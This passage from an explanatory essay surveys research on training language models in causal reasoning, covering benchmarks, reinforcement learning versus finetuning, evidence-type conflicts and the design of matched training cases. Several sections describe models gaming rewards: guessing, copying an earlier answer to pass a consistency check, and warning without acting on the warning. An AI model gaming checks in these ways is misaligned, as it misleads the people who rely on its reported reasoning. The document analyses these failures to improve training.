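The skill carried over best to questions similar to those used in training. GRPO raised the model's score from 57.7% to 71.9% on CLadder, which, like the training questions, supplies the graph and probabilities. The gains were smaller on CLEAR, which tests understanding of causal graphs (43.3% to 47.2%), and on CausalProbe-E, which draws on news articles (80.3% to 80.5%).

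Training on nonsense names seems to have helped. A model trained only on questions with sensible names still got 89% of the standard questions right, but only 53% of those where the quantity was not named. The model trained on all three kinds of name got about 91% of the latter right. Removing the reward for a particular reasoning format also lowered that score, to 65%.

### Observing a variable and setting it

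*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares training on observational, interventional and counterfactual questions. The prompts specify a complete causal model of ten yes-or-no variables, including every probability.

Three variables from a graph in the paper, here called A, B and C, show the difference between the first two kinds of question. A influences B and C, and B influences C. A is 1 in 49% of cases. B is 0 in 36% of cases where A is 1 and in 2% of cases where A is 0. When B is 0, C is 1 in 75% of cases if A is 1 and in 6% if A is 0.

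If someone observes that B is 0, the probability that A is 1 is 94.5%, so the chance that C is 1 is 0.945 × 75% + 0.055 × 6% = 71%. If someone instead sets B to 0, this gives no information about A, which still has a 49% chance of being 1, so the chance that C is 1 is 0.49 × 75% + 0.51 × 6% = 40%.

Lu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 8,000 questions of one kind at a time. An answer counted as correct only if its probabilities were within 0.01 of the true ones. The table shows each model's accuracy on the kind of question it was trained on, with online reinforcement learning first and supervised finetuning second. It excludes questions where the observation or intervention made no measurable difference.

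| Model size (parameters) | Observational | Interventional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 26% / 36% | 50% / 56% | 7% / 11% |
| 7 billion | 57% / 40% | 90% / 58% | 14% / 15% |
| 32 billion | 78% / 48% | 97% / 70% | 16% / 18% |

Reinforcement learning worked better for the two larger models on observational and interventional questions, but it had no advantage elsewhere. It needs some successes to reward, and the smallest model rarely got an answer right by working through the steps, so that model learned to skip them and guess. On the counterfactual questions, Lu and colleagues saw no model try to infer the chance factors, which the standard method requires. Explaining a method in the prompt hardly helped.

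Interventional questions were easier than observational ones, the reverse of their order in Pearl's hierarchy. The hierarchy ranks questions by the knowledge needed to answer them, but here the prompt supplies all of that knowledge. Only the calculation remains, and it takes an extra step for observational questions, which require reasoning from the observation back to its causes, as with A above.

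Much of reinforcement learning's advantage came from writing out the steps, because the supervised models in the main comparison had to answer immediately. Before any training, the 32-billion-parameter model got 89% of the interventional questions right when it could reason first, compared with 70% after supervised finetuning without reasoning. Reinforcement learning's advantage was greatest on interventional questions with many variables, where the large model scored 86% after reinforcement learning and 22% after supervised finetuning.

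Reinforcement learning on observational questions alone also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on interventional questions from 51% to 88%. According to a language model that checked the reasoning, reinforcement learning reduced derivation errors, which include treating an intervention as an observation. However, each prompt states whether someone observed the variable or set it. The models learned to calculate correctly when given this information, which hospital records rarely include.

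### When observational records win

A model may also have passive records and experimental results that disagree. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) studied which kind of evidence a model follows. The models were small transformers, most with 25.7 million parameters, trained from scratch on records from invented systems instead of ordinary text. In each of 50 test systems, a hidden variable pushed X and Y in opposite directions, so they correlated negatively even though raising X raised Y. The model saw a few records and then predicted Y when X was set to each of five values. Its predictions had the right direction if they rose with X.

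Training on more interventional examples did not teach the models the direction of the effect when the records in the prompt were purely observational. As the share of interventional training examples rose from 0% to 100%, the predicted effect grew from 0.17 to 0.38 in size but kept the wrong sign. This is expected in theory, because observational records alone do not determine an effect when there is a hidden confounder.

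The kind of record in the prompt mattered much more. Xun trained three models on interventional questions alone, giving each model a different kind of record, and tested each with the kind it had trained on.

| Records in the prompt | Right direction | Nearly flat | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observational and experimental | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experimental | 41 | 5 | 4 |

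The four errors in the last row are no more than one would expect from noise. The experimental records vary so much that even a perfect reader would get the direction wrong in about 9% of systems.

The middle row is the most informative because this model had experimental results and often contradicted them. Doubling the number of experimental records did not help. When Xun instead deleted the observational records, without retraining, the model got the direction right in seven of nine systems. It had learned to use experimental records but did not do so when observational records were also present.

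The interference grew with the number of passive records. Across the same 37 systems, the model was right in 31 with one passive record, 22 with two and 17 with four. In another comparison, it was right in 16 of 33 systems with four genuine passive records, 21 with passive records from a different system, and 25 when Xun replaced the passive records' values with zeros. So any realistic values lowered the model's accuracy somewhat, and the system's own misleading correlation probably lowered it further.

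The 41 correct answers in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because raising X raised Y in every training and test system. A model that always predicted a rise would have scored 50 out of 50. Xun found this problem by testing the models on systems from CLadder. The true effect was negative in 27 of these systems, and the model trained on experimental records predicted a positive effect in 24 of those 27.

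Xun then retrained the models with effects in both directions. On systems like those in training, the model trained on experimental records now recovered 74% of the true effect on average, so it had learned to infer the direction from the evidence. On CLadder's systems, it still leaned toward positive answers. The model retrained on mixed records learned almost nothing about the effect, which strengthens the case against mixing the two kinds of record.

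We can't tell from this whether large language models have the same weakness. A version with 0.93 billion parameters still reversed the effect more often with mixed records (14 of 44 systems) than with experimental ones (3 of 50). But even with experimental records alone, its predictions were nearly flat in 33 of the 50 systems. The far more capable GPT-6 models in ACED-REPAIR could often identify false correlations after running experiments.

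Xun's records also label every intervention, so these models did not have to infer how the data arose. They gave the labels too little weight. For someone building an agent, this suggests testing whether the agent revises its conclusion when its own experiment contradicts a long historical record.

### Changing a premise and changing it back

Training on counterfactuals usually requires correct answers. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes double counterfactual consistency, a check that doesn't need them. The model answers a question, changes something in it and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. For example, 12 pens at $2 each cost $24. If the price were $3, they would cost $36. With the price back at $2, the answer should again be $24. The model passes if its first and third answers match.

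The researchers used the check in two ways on six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. They either discarded answers that failed and asked again, which took about four attempts on average, or used a pass as the reward in reinforcement learning. Both methods improved accuracy on math word problems with an added condition or irrelevant information, and reinforcement learning worked slightly better. Qwen models did worse than usual on the problems with irrelevant information because the worked examples in the prompt disrupted their reasoning, but they improved when given only instructions. Only the Llama models improved on questions about altered computer programs. The models improved little or not at all on the original word problems.

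A model can pass without reasoning well. Its first answer is in its context when it writes the third, so it may learn to copy the first. Lin and colleagues limit this by stopping the training early, and suggest separate prompts as a remedy that takes more compute. A model can also pass with a wrong middle answer, such as $35 for 12 pens at $3, because it doesn't need that figure to answer the restored question. The first answer can be wrong too, since a model that gives $26 as both its first and third answers passes.

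The check also has little to do with how data arose. Changing the price in a word problem is an intervention only in the sense of editing a premise. The problem contains no records of a shopkeeper setting prices by some rule, so the model has no policy to notice. The training rewards the model for following a stated change through and then reversing it.

### An argued limit on training

In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) argue that several training methods can't succeed on an important class of problems however much data they use. They study the Corr2Cause task, in which a model reads which variables correlate and judges a claim about the causal graph. The difficult cases are "near-misses", graphs that differ in principle but produce very similar data.

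The argument treats a trained model as a kernel predictor, which scores an answer by how similar it is to training examples, using a fixed measure of similarity. Suppose a right answer and a wrong one have a similarity of at least 1 − δ, where 1 means that their internal representations point in the same direction. Then

score of right answer − score of wrong answer ≤ Bκ√(2δ).

Here B limits how heavily the predictor can weight any feature, and κ limits the size of its internal representations. If δ becomes 100 times smaller, the largest possible difference in scores becomes 10 times smaller. Roy and Parbhoo argue that as the number of variables d grows, the words that distinguish two near-misses become a vanishing share of the text, and δ shrinks like 1/d². The largest possible difference in scores then shrinks like 1/d, so the predictor can keep the answers apart only if B grows without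 limit.

For a predictor of this kind, the inequality follows from a standard result in geometry if the two representations are equally long. Whether it applies to language models depends on the other assumptions. Training must be "lazy", meaning the network changes so little that its measure of similarity stays fixed. B must stay bounded, and similarity must follow the share of words two texts have in common. Roy and Parbhoo hold that supervised finetuning, direct preference optimization (an offline form of reinforcement learning), and learning from examples in a prompt all fit this description.

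These conditions aren't guaranteed in full finetuning, where every weight can change. A network can learn to represent two nearly identical texts very differently, for instance when a single "not" reverses the answer. The bound calculated from the original similarities then no longer applies. Some finetuning may change a model so little that the lazy approximation is good, but someone would have to measure this in each case. The theorem therefore describes an idealized learner and doesn't set a general limit on finetuning. The paper also doesn't apply the theorem to online reinforcement learning, which did best on CauGym.

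The paper's main example confuses two problems. It calls a chain, A → B → C, and a fork, A ← B → C, near-misses. But like the three graphs in the earlier Corr2Cause example, they imply exactly the same correlations and independencies, so no method could choose between them from such data. True near-misses leave some difference in the data, and failing to use it would be the learner's error.

Roy and Parbhoo instead leave the final decision to a separate program. The language model, which receives no further training, first proposes several candidate graphs. The program then finds the question that would best divide the candidates, such as "Does C change if someone sets A?" It asks the model this question, takes the majority of three answers and updates the probability of each graph by Bayes' rule, assuming the answers are right 90% of the time. If two graphs start out equally likely, one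 answer raises the favored graph's probability to 90%. A second answer favoring the same graph raises it to 98.8%, and a third to 99.9%.

The "experiments" in this procedure are questions to the same language model, not real interventions, so they add no evidence about the world and cannot settle whether a chain or a fork produced the data. The paper's guarantee also requires that the model answer these questions correctly more than half the time and that the true graph be among the candidates. If the model repeatedly makes the same mistake, the program will assign high confidence to the wrong graph.

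The procedure helped models that had not been finetuned. On Corr2Cause, it raised GLM-5.1's score from 34.2 to 93.2 on a scale that penalizes both missed and false claims. But ordinary finetuning worked better for LLaMA-7B, the only model with results for both approaches, which scored 92.0 after finetuning and 72.6 with the procedure.

On a new version with 7 to 24 variables, GLM-5.1 with the procedure scored 91% on the smallest graphs and 80% on the largest. A finetuned RoBERTa-Large, an older model with only 355 million parameters, fell from 70% to 35%. The difference in size alone makes this a poor comparison of methods. The correct answer to every question in this version is "no", so a program that always output "no" would score 100%. The finetuned model's decline shows that it answered "yes" more often on larger graphs, but not necessarily that it couldn't tell similar graphs apart.

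### Cases that differ only in how the data arose

A different objection, from Chang's *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), is that predicting text gives a model no signal for separating observation from intervention. This is too strong, because text can report experiments, and Butkus and Kriegeskorte's transformer learned from text that labeled experiments. But Chang also points out that rewarding correct answers reinforces any bad reasoning that produces them. In his own test, for example, the right answer in all 1,360 scenarios is that the causal claim is invalid, so a model rewarded for its verdicts could learn to reject every causal claim.

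Matched cases would prevent this. Suppose 200 pupils at a school received tutoring and 60% of them passed an exam, compared with 75% of 800 other pupils. In one version, teachers chose pupils for tutoring because they were falling behind. In the other, the school chose them by lottery. The 15-point gap provides little evidence about tutoring's effect in the first version but good evidence of harm in the second. If the head teacher asks whether to expand the program, a good adviser would warn about the comparison only in the first version.

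A prompt that states how the school chose the pupils trains a model to use that information. To train the model to notice how they were chosen, the prompt has to leave out the explanation but include some trace of the selection. The table could show last year's marks, averaging 45 for tutored pupils and 62 for the others in the first version, and about 59 for both groups in the second. Other possible traces are a sharp cutoff in the marks, a column of lottery numbers or a note that someone "referred" a pupil.

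Some training cases should contain no trace of whether the data came from observation or intervention. The prompts are then identical for both origins, and the right response is to ask how the school chose the pupils. Without such cases, a model might learn to claim it knows the origin when it can't.

Scoring the two versions together would remove the reward for general caution. A model that always warns gets one of the two right, and so does a model that never warns. If a model must get both right to earn a point, each of these models scores zero, and a model that warns at random half the time scores 25%.

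The user's question should also vary. If the head teacher only wants to predict how many tutored pupils will pass next year under the same arrangement, 60% is a reasonable forecast in either version, and a warning about confounding would be a distraction. The insurer in the pneumonia example likewise didn't need a corrected model.

A model could still learn a shortcut, such as warning whenever teachers choose the pupils and trusting every lottery. To prevent this, the examples should include some teachers who choose pupils by an irrelevant rule, such as alphabetical order, and some lottery winners who drop out for reasons related to their marks. Xun's results suggest including effects in both directions, and the CauGym results suggest mixing familiar names with nonsense ones. The test should use kinds of rule absent from training. For example, a model trained on schools that tutor weak pupils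 could be tested on a phone app that mostly reaches sick people, or a thermostat that hides the effect of a furnace.

If the aim is to train models to flag past interventions in their data, the request should not mention causes, and the grader should look at what the model does as well as what it says. Rewarding the warning alone could widen the gap that Zhang and Coston found between models' warnings and their code.

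Simulation would make much of this training easier. One structural causal model can generate both versions of a case and supply the true effect, so online reinforcement learning could work without human graders. Lu and colleagues' results suggest this would work only for models that already succeed some of the time, but Zhang and Coston's figures suggest recent models do.

Background knowledge is harder to simulate. People suspect that a policy shaped real data because they know, for example, that teachers refer struggling pupils. Simulated systems with randomly assigned causes can't teach this, and training on too many of them might teach a model to ignore background knowledge, so training would also need real datasets with documented origins. The Infant Health and Development Program data provide one nearly matched pair, the original randomized trial and the altered version that GPT-5.3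 treated as randomized. Because the trial is famous, a model could pass by having memorized it, so less familiar pairs would make a better test.
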